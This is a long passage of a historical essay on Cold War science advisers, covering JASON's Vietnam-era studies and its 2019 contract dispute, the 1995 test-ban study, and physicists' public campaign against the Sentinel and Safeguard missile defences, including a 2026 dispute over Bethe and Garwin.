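As research directors, York and Brown could make decisions, not just recommend them as advisers did. Nixon could ignore Garwin's report against the supersonic airliner, but the supporters of Saturn had to fight York's decision. The directors' power depended on the Secretary and the President, and it worked best against projects with few supporters. In the test ban dispute, Agnew and Batzel, who had no say over foreign policy, probably had more influence than York did as an ambassador, because any treaty needed 67 votes in the Senate and senators were likely to ask the laboratory directors whether the weapons would still work.

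It is unclear how much their offices shaped these men's views. Foster opposed the 1963 treaty while running Livermore, and Brown testified for it while working for McNamara. But Foster still advocated new weapons after he moved into Brown's old job, so the Johnson administration seems to have selected a man whose opinions were already settled. Brown is harder to judge. He could have supported the treaty because he worked for Kennedy, or Kennedy's administration could have chosen him because he was open to such agreements. York's public criticism came after he had left both weapons work and the Pentagon. Leaving may have changed his mind, or only freed him to say what he thought.

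Working at Livermore can explain why all three men understood weapons and knew the people who built them, but not why they disagreed about policy. People who stayed at the laboratory did not all agree either. In the 1980s members of Congress asked Batzel to let Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, study whether the stockpile needed testing, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. Kidder concluded that the country could keep its existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests, and the laboratory's managers disputed his findings.

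York suggested another explanation in his oral history for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, which discusses differences between Manhattan Project veterans and the scientists who came to weapons work during the Cold War. York joined the wartime project at 21, while Brown and Foster never worked on it. But Agnew joined before York, in 1942, and in the 1980s he described himself as more of a hawk than Ronald Reagan.

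## JASON from the Vietnam barrier to the 2019 contract dispute

JASON let physicists work on secret defence problems without leaving their universities for a weapons laboratory or the Pentagon. In the late 1950s the physicist John Wheeler proposed that a few dozen leading academic scientists give the government blunt advice, and from 1960 a group of them met every June and July. Early members included Freeman Dyson and the future Nobel laureates Steven Weinberg, Murray Gell-Mann and Leon Lederman, according to a review of Ann Finkbeiner's history of the group quoted in *Why did Defense end its contract with the legendary Jason group?* (Mecklin, 2019).

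### How the group works

JASON chooses its own members through a steering committee, according to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in an archival directory. *JASON Abides*, a post from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that officials therefore cannot skew the studies by appointing political allies. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that then sponsored JASON, dropped the group after it refused to admit three people the agency had chosen. Another Pentagon office soon took over the sponsorship. One drawback of self-selection is that members may pick successors who think as they do.

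JASON had about forty members in the early 1970s and has about seventy now. Members hold security clearances, keep their university posts and do most of their JASON work in the summer, in La Jolla, California. The review that Mecklin quotes put their pay at $850 a day in the mid-2000s. It described some members as wanting to serve the country or reduce the danger of nuclear war, and others as liking access to secrets or solving hard puzzles.

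JASON's members have salaries elsewhere, but the group depends on a government contract. A non-profit contractor receives the money and arranges travel, meetings and secure rooms. The Institute for Defense Analyses did this until 1972, the Stanford Research Institute until 1982, and the MITRE Corporation has done it since. Until 2019, the Pentagon had a five-year master contract with MITRE, under which any government agency could order a study (Aftergood, 2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*).

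Other agencies ordered about 15 studies a year, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*, and each agency owned the report it had paid for. Most of the reports are secret or restricted. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified 2016 report on measuring crop production because it counted as internal deliberation. This privacy lets JASON tell a sponsor that an idea is bad without embarrassing anyone, but it also lets the sponsor ignore the advice without outsiders noticing.

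### The 1966 study of the bombing

The United States began regular bombing of North Vietnam in early 1965 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, partly to stop men and supplies from reaching communist forces in the South. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that destroying the North's petroleum stores would do more damage than striking any other single set of targets. The strikes started on 29 June 1966 and reportedly destroyed 70 per cent of bulk storage capacity in the first month. The North Vietnamese responded by importing more fuel in drums and scattering it around the country, and supplies kept moving. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study based on the Pentagon Papers, describes this failure in detail.

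In the summer of 1966 JASON assessed the whole bombing campaign and concluded that, as of July, it had had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South at the current level. Most of the supplies came from the Soviet Union and China, so the North had few factories worth destroying. Its people were good at improvising transport, and foreign aid more than made up for the damage. The scientists doubted that mining the harbours or flying more missions would change this. They also found no sign that the bombing was weakening the will of the North's leaders.

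Little of this was new to the government. The scientists described their findings as "merely sharpened conclusions of numerous Intelligence summaries", and the CIA had reported in March that air attacks almost certainly could not reduce the flow of essential supplies by much. But JASON had no bombing programme to protect, and its members' reputations made the conclusion harder to dismiss.

### The electronic barrier

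JASON proposed another way to block the supply routes. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman of the Institute for Defense Analyses recalls working out the basic scheme with five members in one afternoon, at a girls' school where the group was meeting. The full study took longer and included detailed research on the routes. Deitchman, Gell-Mann, Lederman and Val Fitch, another future Nobel laureate, helped write the report, *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (1966).

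The plan relied mainly on aircraft because troops could not easily hold a line through the jungles of Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines and acoustic sensors along the trails. The sensors would pick up the sound of people or trucks and transmit it by radio, and other aircraft would bomb the place the sound came from.

A book quoted by the blogger bfeldman68 in *Sensor weapon used in Vietnam that Jason Project's university professors developed* dates the briefing of Defense Secretary McNamara to 30 August. The former White House science advisers George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner were among the scientists who briefed him. McNamara sent the concept to the Joint Chiefs four days later, and by 15 September he had put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of the project. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1966) replied on 17 September that they recognised the idea's potential.

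In October McNamara recommended the barrier to President Johnson. His plan, set out by McNamara, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, had two parts:

- In the east, from the sea across the neck of South Vietnam, troops would guard a line of fences, wire and sensors with artillery and aircraft behind it.
- In the west, mainly in Laos, aircraft would lay mines and acoustic sensors and bomb whatever the sensors detected.

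He estimated that the barrier would cost about $1 billion and require 10,000 to 20,000 troops, and he admitted that it might not be fully effective at first. He attached JASON's findings to the same memorandum, in which he advised Johnson not to increase the bombing of the North. The bombing had already tripled since the end of 1965, to about 12,000 attack sorties a month.

In a telephone call on 12 December, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, McNamara told Johnson that most military leaders opposed the barrier because they disliked static defence on principle. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, seemed willing to build it but wanted extra troops to monitor it.

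The Pentagon Papers credit JASON with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara, a judgment based partly on how quickly he adopted the barrier. Rolling Thunder Remembered's *RIPPLE SALVO… #203… ROLLING THUNDER GETS A…. D+…*, a post by a blogger who once worked in the Pentagon's systems analysis office, argues instead that McNamara had settled on a barrier by March 1966 and used eminent scientists to sell it. The post offers no document that proves this, but the idea did predate JASON's study, because the Harvard law professor Roger Fisher had suggested a barrier to the Pentagon in January 1966.

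JASON probably had more influence on the barrier than on McNamara's opinion of the bombing. He was probably looking for an alternative to more bombing before the scientists met, and the failure of the petroleum strikes would have disappointed him even without their help. But he still needed a design that looked workable and some authority to set against the Joint Chiefs, and JASON gave him both within a few months.

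### Igloo White

The Marines started the eastern strip in 1967, but the military never finished it. The western part became Igloo White, which the Air Force operated over the Laotian supply routes from late 1967 until early 1973. Aircraft dropped thousands of sensors that detected sound or ground vibrations. Other aircraft circled and relayed the signals to a computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where analysts estimated the positions of truck convoys and called in strikes.

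The scientists had offered the barrier as an alternative to bombing the North, but the government used it alongside the bombing. McNamara had proposed only holding the bombing steady, and in 1967 Johnson approved new targets. When Johnson stopped bombing the North in 1968, the Air Force sent many of the available aircraft to Laos, where Igloo White helped them find targets.

The scientists did not control whether the bombing of the North continued, but the bombing in Laos was close to what they had proposed. Their design had included mines and bombs from the beginning, and they intended these weapons to kill people on the trails.

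Igloo White did not close the supply routes. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed tens of thousands of trucks, but intelligence analysts heavily discounted the figure, partly because reconnaissance flights found too few wrecks. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam still supplied a full-scale invasion of the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Nobody knows how much more would have arrived without the sensors, so the system may have made the war harder for the North. Its technology was a more lasting success. In WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On*, Finkbeiner says the programme laid the groundwork for modern electronic warfare, in which sensors give troops detailed information about a battlefield.

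JASON studied the bombing again in 1967 and judged it more harshly. Its members found that the flow of men and supplies had greatly increased since the bombing began, and that it depended on the intentions of North Vietnam's leaders rather than on their capacity under the bombing. Johnson's decision to halt the bombing in 1968 was consistent with their advice, but by then he faced heavy losses, a divided country and the prospect of negotiations, any of which could explain the decision.

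### The study of tactical nuclear weapons

Four members studied the use of nuclear weapons in Vietnam on their own initiative. In the spring of 1966, Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official with access to Johnson suggest that it might be a good idea to "toss in a nuke from time to time". The Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today* reports that the remark appalled Dyson, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, who decided to study whether such weapons would be useful. The cover of their report is dated March 1967, but Weinberg later reasoned that they must have done the work in the summer of 1966, when the barrier study also took place.

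Dyson, Gomer and colleagues wrote *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* as military analysts. Their stated purpose was to evaluate the military consequences of using the weapons. They also considered what would happen if the other side used nuclear weapons against American forces, with the harbour at Da Nang and a helicopter base at An Khe as examples. Large fixed bases like these were much better nuclear targets than small units hidden in a forest, so a nuclear war in Vietnam could have hurt the Americans more than their enemy.

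The four found that tactical nuclear weapons "would offer the U.S. no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", as Kucia quotes in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* shows that they expected almost every Asian government to condemn the United States and thought Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They called the overall political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

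The United States never used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but no known document shows that the report influenced a decision. Its best chance to do so came early in 1968, when Westmoreland began planning for their possible use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh. Soon after learning of the planning, Johnson ordered him to stop. Johnson had strong reasons of his own, including fear of war with China, and nothing on record connects his order with JASON. The report had a clearer effect once it became public. In March 2003, days after its release, a senator cited it in a speech against any first use of nuclear weapons (Congressional Record, 2003).

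The study's cool tone suited Pentagon officials, who could have dismissed a moral appeal as outside the physicists' expertise. It later offended readers who thought nobody should calculate such things. Mecklin lists the study among JASON's Vietnam work that critics attacked on ethical grounds, even though it advised against using the weapons.

### The protests of 1972

The Pentagon Papers, which newspapers began publishing in June 1971, revealed JASON's part in the war. Protesters soon confronted JASON members at their universities and lectures. In April 1972 demonstrators occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several members taught. That June, protesters in Paris stopped Gell-Mann from lecturing at the Collège de France.

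Antiwar scientists in Berkeley made the case against JASON in a pamphlet, *SCIENCE AGAINST THE PEOPLE*, available online from Parallel Narratives. They objected that members kept their public image as esteemed professors while secretly helping the Defense Department. When asked about this work, members said they were "not free to answer".

Some members defended themselves by saying that they could restrain the military better from inside, and that they had proposed the barrier to get the bombing stopped. The leaked documents partly supported them by showing that JASON had told McNamara the bombing was failing. Without the leak, members could not have proved this without breaking secrecy rules. But the documents also showed that they had helped design a weapon system for the war, and a good motive does not answer that objection. According to Mecklin, some of the scientists involved later came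 to agree with the ethical criticism.

The work made students and fellow scientists trust JASON's members less, but it did not reduce officials' trust in them. The government kept ordering studies from JASON, which outlived the President's Science Advisory Committee.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

In 1995 the Clinton administration had to determine whether American warheads would stay reliable without explosive tests, a question that had divided Carter's advisers in 1978. A JASON group led by the physicist Sidney Drell studied the question that summer. Several veteran weapons designers took part alongside regular members such as Dyson and Garwin. The group concluded that the United States could maintain an effective stockpile under a comprehensive test ban.

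The remaining dispute was about very small tests. The Defense Department wanted a treaty that allowed them, but JASON's group thought they would add little to confidence in the existing weapons. On 11 August Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and he signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996. Mecklin's source says Clinton did so partly because of JASON's conclusion.

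The claim is reasonable, especially for the ban on small tests, where the decision followed the advice closely and went against the Pentagon's wishes. JASON probably mattered less to the decision to seek a treaty at all, since the United States had stopped testing in 1992 and Clinton already favoured a ban. The directors of the weapons laboratories also told him that they could maintain the stockpile if the government paid for a large programme of experiments and computer simulation. Their predecessors had helped to defeat Carter's test ban, but this time the outside study supported an agreement that the laboratories had accepted.

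The Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force, so Defense One goes too far in writing that the study "helped the treaty become reality". JASON influenced the President's negotiating position but could not secure the 67 Senate votes needed for ratification.

### The 2019 contract dispute

JASON's five-year contract was due to expire on 31 March 2019. The Pentagon had asked for bids on a new one but cancelled the competition on 28 March. It told MITRE that it now needed only one study, so an open-ended contract did "not make economic sense". This threatened all of JASON's work, since other agencies used the same contract to order their own studies. The cancellation became public on 9 April, when Representative Jim Cooper raised it at a hearing.

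Saving money was a weak reason for ending the contract, since JASON cost several million dollars a year while the Pentagon was requesting $104 billion for research and engineering, and other agencies paid for the studies they ordered. Aftergood, who told National Public Radio that JASON had offered "the opposite of cheerleading", suspected that officials had tired of candid criticism.

Michael Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering, refused to renew JASON's contract, but no published evidence links his decision to a particular report that displeased him. A former intelligence official quoted by Defense News saw no sinister motive and thought outsiders overrated the group. He had come across one JASON study in more than ten years, and he thought its findings "didn't really represent reality". Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, regretted the loss of scientific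 expertise but wanted to know who had used JASON's work. Their doubts are fair, since secrecy makes it impossible to check how useful most JASON studies were.

JASON survived because it had other clients. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, wanted studies that JASON had already started or planned. In late April it offered to take over from the Pentagon. According to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019), the NNSA gave MITRE an eight-month, $5 million contract in June for three studies, on cyber security, nuclear explosions at high altitude and the ageing of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Unlike the Pentagon's contract, it covered only the NNSA's own studies.

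Members of both parties in Congress also objected. According to FAS, they sent the Acting Secretary of Defense a letter on 3 May asking him to help find JASON a permanent home. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress then required the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group on terms similar to the old one. FAS reported that the act moved responsibility from Griffin's office to the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and called for new studies on electronic warfare and a replacement for the W78 warhead.

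The Pentagon was slow to comply. In early 2020 the NNSA extended its own JASON contract for up to a year to give the Pentagon time, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million for JASON's overheads. The Pentagon awarded MITRE a new master contract in 2021.

The research and engineering office, which had dropped JASON in 2019, is paying for it again. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks government contracts, lists an order from that office to MITRE worth up to $7.0 million for managing JASON from March 2026 to February 2027. The master contract was due to expire on 27 August 2026, and in May the Pentagon began looking for an organisation to manage JASON under a new one (HigherGov, *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*). It planned to consider only university-affiliated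 and federally funded research centres, because it wanted a manager without conflicts of interest. The manager would hold at least four meetings a year and deliver reports to each agency that sponsored a study. The notice named no current studies.

JASON has also remained separate while the Pentagon reorganises its other scientific advisers. By February 2026, the research and engineering office had combined the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board into one panel of 18 experts, according to Edwards (2026) in *Mitch Nikolich, James Gosler Join DOW Science, Technology & Innovation Board*.

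## Advisers who opposed missile defence in public, 1967 to 1972

JASON's criticism of the bombing became public only through a leak. In the dispute over missile defence, scientists with the same kind of access took their objections to Congress and the press themselves.

The armed services had wanted a defence against long-range missiles since 1957, when the Army proposed a $6.7 billion system within weeks of Sputnik. Eisenhower and Kennedy refused to deploy such systems on their scientists' advice, and in 1965 Johnson sided with McNamara against a $20 billion version. *Advising or Legitimizing*, part of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book, describes how this resistance gave way in 1967. The Soviet Union was building defences around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs were campaigning openly for an American system, and an election was approaching.

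In a last attempt to change Johnson's mind, McNamara invited every past and present presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet the President. All of them except John Foster, the research director at the time, argued against deployment. On 14 September Richard Nixon, who was seeking the Republican nomination, threatened to make missile defence an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced Sentinel, a "light" ABM system against China. Sceptics suggested that its real purpose was to counter the Republicans.

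### How Sentinel would work

McNamara gave Sentinel three purposes. It would protect the whole country from the small missile force that China was expected to build, stop a Soviet missile launched by accident, and give the Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, some protection against a Soviet attack.

Large radars would detect warheads while they were still in space, and computers would predict their paths. A long-range interceptor called Spartan would destroy each warhead above the atmosphere with a nuclear explosion. Spartan had a range of about 400 miles, so the planners thought fifteen bases could cover the country. A much faster, short-range missile called Sprint would attack warheads that got past Spartan and entered the atmosphere. Sprint could defend only a small area, and in Sentinel it was meant to protect the radars and the Minuteman fields.

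### Bethe and Garwin's objections

Hans Bethe had privately advised against deploying missile defences for years. In June 1967 he explained the difficulties in a lecture at the University of Wisconsin, hoping to prepare other scientists for a public debate. After Johnson decided to deploy the Sentinel system, Bethe got the Defense Department's permission to add previously secret material. That December he and Richard Garwin spoke at a large scientific meeting, where the publisher of Scientific American asked them for an article. It appeared in March 1968. *Stopping Sentinel*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, judges that the article probably did more than any other document to turn scientists against the system.

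Bethe and Garwin described cheap ways to defeat a missile defence, including decoys. Space has no air to slow things down, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker could release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them, or scatter clouds of short wires that reflect radar. Air resistance would slow the light objects as they fell into the atmosphere and reveal the warhead, but too late for Spartan to intercept it. Only Sprint, which protected very little territory, could still reach it.

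An attacker could also blind the radars by exploding one warhead early, high in the atmosphere. The explosion strips electrons from atoms in the air over a wide region, and the free electrons absorb and bend radar waves. For some minutes, the radars cannot detect what is coming through or behind that region. The defenders' own nuclear interceptors could cause the same kind of blackout.

Even a defence with perfect radar could run out of interceptors. Suppose a base has 100 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target. Firing two at every object raises that chance to 99 per cent if failures are independent, but the base can then engage only 50 objects. An attacker who sends 60 warheads or convincing decoys will get at least ten past it. The two physicists also expected the Soviet Union to respond to a larger American defence by building more missiles, and feared that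 a light system would lead to demands for a heavy one.

These objections were strongest against a defence of cities, because a single large warhead can destroy much of a city. A defence of buried missiles can let many warheads through and still leave enough missiles to retaliate. Someone could therefore reject Sentinel as a defence of cities and still favour research on protecting Minuteman missiles. This became important in 2026, when a historian questioned the two men's sincerity.

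### Missile bases near cities

Foster and his deputy chose to put many of the bases next to large cities. On 15 November 1967 the Army named the first ten areas it would survey, and eight were near cities such as Boston, Chicago and Seattle. A light defence didn't need bases so close to cities, because of Spartan's range. The only technical reason to put them there was to allow the system to grow into a heavy defence of cities against Soviet missiles. McNamara had rejected such a defence as infeasible at any price.

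Newell Mack, a biophysics graduate student in Seattle, noticed the contradiction and wrote to Bethe about it. He also wrote to newspapers and city officials elsewhere and found that at least seven of the first ten proposed sites were very close to population centres. The Seattle site was an old Army base that the city had planned to turn into a park, so the mayor already opposed the Army. Scientists at the University of Washington briefed him and local groups. When the Army's spokesmen disputed their arguments, Senator Henry Jackson arranged a secret briefing for one of the scientists, Edward Stern, who held a clearance. Stern told his colleagues that he could not give details but that their arguments were right.

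Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory led the opposition near Chicago. John Erskine learned of a proposed missile site from his local newspaper in October 1968. He and his colleagues studied the published evidence for two weeks and then contacted journalists. On 15 November, two-inch headlines about missiles in the suburbs appeared in Chicago. At a meeting in Westchester, one of those suburbs, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people voted against the site. The Army moved the proposed site to Libertyville, a more conservative suburb, and Foster flew there on 19 December to defend the plan. He admitted that Sentinel might "thicken" into a defence against Soviet missiles. Erskine's group handed out maps of the sixty square miles that one exploding warhead would flatten and burn.

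The physicists' main worry was the arms race, but they won audiences by talking about accidental explosions. David Inglis, one of the group's leaders, said they used the danger to "wake people up". Such an accident was very unlikely, and the Army insisted that it was impossible. The physicists answered that the government had acknowledged the possibility in its own handbook on nuclear weapons, and that an accident might be as likely as a Chinese attack on Chicago. Their claim was accurate, but it somewhat misled the public about why they opposed the system.

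More than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, early in 1969. A former Army official who was there wrote to Foster the next morning that Congress might well have to cancel Sentinel if people elsewhere reacted the same way. At the end of February Nixon's Defense Secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on Sentinel. On 14 March Nixon moved the sites away from the cities, renamed the system Safeguard, and made its main purpose the defence of Minuteman against a surprise Soviet attack.

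The scientists fairly clearly influenced the decision to move the sites away from the cities. A Defense Department study found that newspapers that had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Argonne group started its campaign. Foster's deputy later said he would have put the sites elsewhere if he had foreseen the outcry. The residents objected to living beside nuclear warheads, but many of the scientists thought the system was unnecessary and feared that remote sites would make it politically acceptable.

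### Misused expert advice

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no witnesses against missile defence. In March 1969 a Foreign Relations subcommittee under Senator Albert Gore invited Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and York, and all four testified against the Johnson administration's plan. Officials responded partly by claiming the support of other experts. Primack and von Hippel use the hearing records to show how often those claims were misleading.

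In his speech announcing Sentinel, McNamara named the seven scientists he had brought to Johnson's office and said they had unanimously advised against a heavy defence. He did not mention that six of them had also opposed the light defence he was announcing.

In 1969 Senator William Fulbright asked Laird for the names of independent scientists who favoured Safeguard, and Laird sent eight. Gore invited four of them to testify. One declined because his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified", and the other three, including Teller, supported deployment without trying to rebut the technical objections. One of the three, Gordon MacDonald, belonged to PSAC. The administration allowed him to testify but asked the other PSAC members, nearly all of whom thought Safeguard senseless, to keep their views confidential.

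David Packard, Laird's deputy, named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside expert he had discussed the matter with. Two days later, Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained why he thought the deployment was unwise. Packard's written answers showed that PSAC had been consulted three days after Nixon announced his decision.

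Foster made the most serious misstatement in June 1970. He told the senators that he had asked a panel, which included opponents of Safeguard, to put politics aside and judge whether the equipment would work. He said the panel had reported that the equipment "will do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to Gore that the panel had taken no such position. According to the panel's report, which the Defense Department released in July, engineers could devise a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman than the next stage of Safeguard. The report recorded no consensus on whether Safeguard could protect the population from China.

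This is good evidence that officials valued scientists' names more than their advice. It also shows that confidentiality gave the government only limited protection. An adviser could publicly correct an official who had misquoted him, and Panofsky, Goldberger and Drell did so without revealing any weapons secrets.

### Wohlstetter, Rathjens and the survival of Minuteman

Nixon's new reason for missile defence raised the question of whether the Minuteman missiles needed protecting. In 1969 George Rathjens, a former Pentagon weapons analyst at MIT, estimated that about a quarter of the 1,000 Minutemen would survive an attack by 500 large Soviet SS-9 missiles with several warheads each. Albert Wohlstetter, who in 1963 had mocked scientists' claims to authority on strategy, put the figure at about 5 per cent.

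They disagreed about the size of the Soviet warheads, how much blast a missile silo could withstand, and whether the Soviet Union could replace missiles that failed at launch. Replacing failed missiles would let an attacker destroy more silos with the same number of warheads. Suppose, for simplicity, that an attacker has 1,500 warheads to use against 1,000 silos, that one warhead in five fails, and that each of the others destroys its target. If the attacker has to assign every warhead in advance, half the silos face one warhead and half face two, and about 120 silos survive. If the attacker can see which missiles have failed and send others, about 1,250 warheads are enough to destroy every silo.

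Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for people who apply mathematics to military and business decisions, to judge whether the testimony had met professional standards. Rathjens and two other critics of Safeguard, Jerome Wiesner and Steven Weinberg, refused to take part, arguing that the society was in no position to judge the wider debate. In its 1971 report, the society's committee sided with Wohlstetter on most of the disputed calculations and concluded that most of the serious errors were in the work of Safeguard's opponents.

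The verdict weakened the opponents' claim that the technical arguments were all on their side, but it did much less to strengthen the case for Safeguard. If Minuteman was as vulnerable as Wohlstetter thought, the country had a reason to protect it, but Foster's own panel had said there were better ways to do so. The United States also had missile submarines, which an attack on silos would not damage. Some of the society's members objected that it had examined one narrow calculation in a dispute about much larger matters, and had done so after only one side agreed to cooperate.

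### The tied vote and the ABM Treaty

On 6 August 1969, the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to block spending on the Safeguard missile defence system. Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it, although a tie would have defeated it anyway. The administration had asked for only two sites, in Montana and North Dakota, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had promised to prove the technology there before building more.

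A year later Nixon asked for money for a third site and for preliminary work on five others. The change of plan angered many senators, and witnesses told them that nobody had answered the technical criticisms of 1969. The Armed Services Committee approved two more sites to defend Minuteman but refused the four meant mainly to protect the population against China, which had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. Even the smaller programme passed narrowly, after a White House aide showed wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American arms negotiator said the talks with Moscow could not succeed without expansion.

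Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country two sites, one near the capital and one defending long-range missiles, with 100 interceptors per site. The Senate approved it that August by 88 votes to 2. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site per country. The United States closed its site in North Dakota within months of completing it.

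The best evidence that domestic opposition influenced the treaty comes from Laird. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, he told Congress that he had accepted the agreement because more than three years of trying had convinced him that Congress would never authorise the full system. The scientists did much to create that resistance, but the cost of the Vietnam War and the residents' protests also contributed. Supporters of Safeguard could also claim some credit, since the Soviet Union had more reason to sign while the United States was building something. Without the scientists, Nixon would probably still have sought an agreement but could have bargained for a larger American system.

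### Wilson's case against Bethe and Garwin

For half a century most accounts treated Bethe and Garwin as insiders who had restrained the military. Benjamin Wilson challenged this view in his 2025 book *Strange Stability*. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, he called men like them "R&D elites" who represented weapons contractors and other powerful defence institutions. He thought the real alternative was disarmament, which would have meant giving up the means of making weapons as well as the weapons. Arms controllers dismissed disarmament as impossible to verify and dangerous, because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson said this argument was also very convenient for the research organisations they worked with. In an endorsement of the book, Alex Wellerstein accepted its conclusion that the defence establishment had "effectively co-opted" these scientists.

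The treaty gives this thesis mixed support. It limited deployment but let each side keep developing land-based defences at test ranges, and it did not restrict research on offensive weapons. However, it banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, which later became an obstacle to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. A doctrine meant only to protect weapons research would not have led to that ban, although the diplomats who negotiated it had their own aims.

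On 5 January 2026 Wilson published "How Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin served the missile defense system they publicly criticized" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In a newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) summarised the article as claiming that Bethe and Garwin became public "opponents" of the Pentagon's systems while they "kept doing private work on behalf of the administration's policy".

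The Bulletin then printed four hostile replies, which it lists in *Hans Bethe*. Frank von Hippel, who had worked with both men, defended their integrity. Herbert Lin, a specialist in technology and security policy, titled his response "Facts and physics still matter". Tom Garwin, Richard's son, called the article a "false and incoherent vilification". The historian Barton Bernstein examined Wilson's evidence document by document. In *Responsibility in scholarship*, Bernstein (2026) referred to the article "as originally published", which suggests that the Bulletin later changed it, but he did not mention a correction.

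### The disputed documents

Some of the dispute concerns the years before the public campaign. Wilson wrote that in 1960 PSAC had found "valid arguments" for Nike-Zeus, an early missile defence. Bernstein replied that the committee had written only that there "may be valid arguments". He also questioned Wilson's claim that Bethe recommended spending $335 million on missile defence that year, since the letter might instead support a cut of $63 million. Wilson seems to have overstated the committee's position. But even if Bernstein is right about the letter, Bethe still supported research, because he recommended reducing the programme's budget rather than ending it.

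Wilson and Bernstein disagreed over an October 1965 report on missile defence by PSAC's Strategic Military Panel. Wilson quoted the 18-page report's recommendations to design and evaluate a system and to continue research. Bernstein agreed that the quotations were accurate but objected that Wilson had left out a warning on the third page that deployment might be to the country's "long-term net disadvantage". He thought that the panel's doubters might have conceded research in order to prevent deployment.

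That is plausible, but it needs evidence about what the eleven members said to one another. Even without that evidence, the full report fits Wilson's general thesis quite well, since the panel supported development but doubted that deployment was wise. The report is poor evidence of duplicity, because Bethe and Garwin opposed deployment in public too.

Wilson also argued that the two men toned down or altered their positions for the 1968 article.

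His evidence is that Bethe and Garwin accepted changes to the text before publication. He admitted that it was "hard to say why" they did so, but concluded that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders. Bernstein called this a leap, and the evidence he discusses does not show what either man was thinking. He also noticed that Scientific American promoted the article by claiming that the methods it described would "nullify" any known missile defence, whereas Bethe and Garwin wrote of reducing a system's effectiveness, which left room for a limited defence, such as one protecting missile silos.

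Wilson could argue that scientists were co-opted without the claim about calculation. He told the Harvard Gazette that scientists had served forces they claimed to oppose "sometimes without realizing they were doing it", and testimony to the two men's integrity cannot refute unwitting co-optation. In the Bulletin, however, he suggested a deliberate strategy, which is much harder to prove.

The charge of concealment is weakest in Garwin's case. In July 1969, weeks before the tied vote, he sent every senator a three-page letter opposing Safeguard. In the third paragraph, he wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He saw no need to defend Minuteman at the time, though he suggested he would support a different system that protected many low-value targets. He also urged other scientists and engineers to speak out. According to Bernstein, Wilson used only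 a tiny part of this letter, in one brief sentence.

The letter confirms Wilson's point that Garwin had worked on the system, and shows that Garwin disclosed this to the people about to vote. The passages Bernstein quotes concern technical work and do not mention payment, and the letter came more than a year after the article that made the two men famous as critics. Garwin later spoke openly about Bethe's weapons work as well. In *The Secret Hans*, Garwin (2006) recalled their summer at Los Alamos in 1951, but a talk given 55 years later is weak evidence of what the public knew in 1968.

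Garwin's inside knowledge also helped other critics. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin*, former colleagues recall that his name on a report protected them from the objection that they had not seen the secret evidence. He could only keep offering that protection if he kept his access, and government work was one way to do so. He therefore had an honourable reason to combine government work with public criticism, but also a reason to avoid a complete break with the Pentagon.

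The evidence of financial ties to defence contractors is weaker for Garwin than for Bethe. Bernstein questioned whether there was firm evidence that Garwin had consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, and thought he probably had not. If Bernstein is right, Matias's report that both men had contracts with weapons makers in 1968 is wrong about Garwin. Garwin still had a possible conflict of interest because his employer, IBM, sold computers to the military, but a salary from a large company is a much weaker link than a fee from a missile builder. Bernstein did not deny that Bethe had financial ties to defence contractors, but objected that Wilson had assumed, without sustained analysis, that they shaped Bethe's views.

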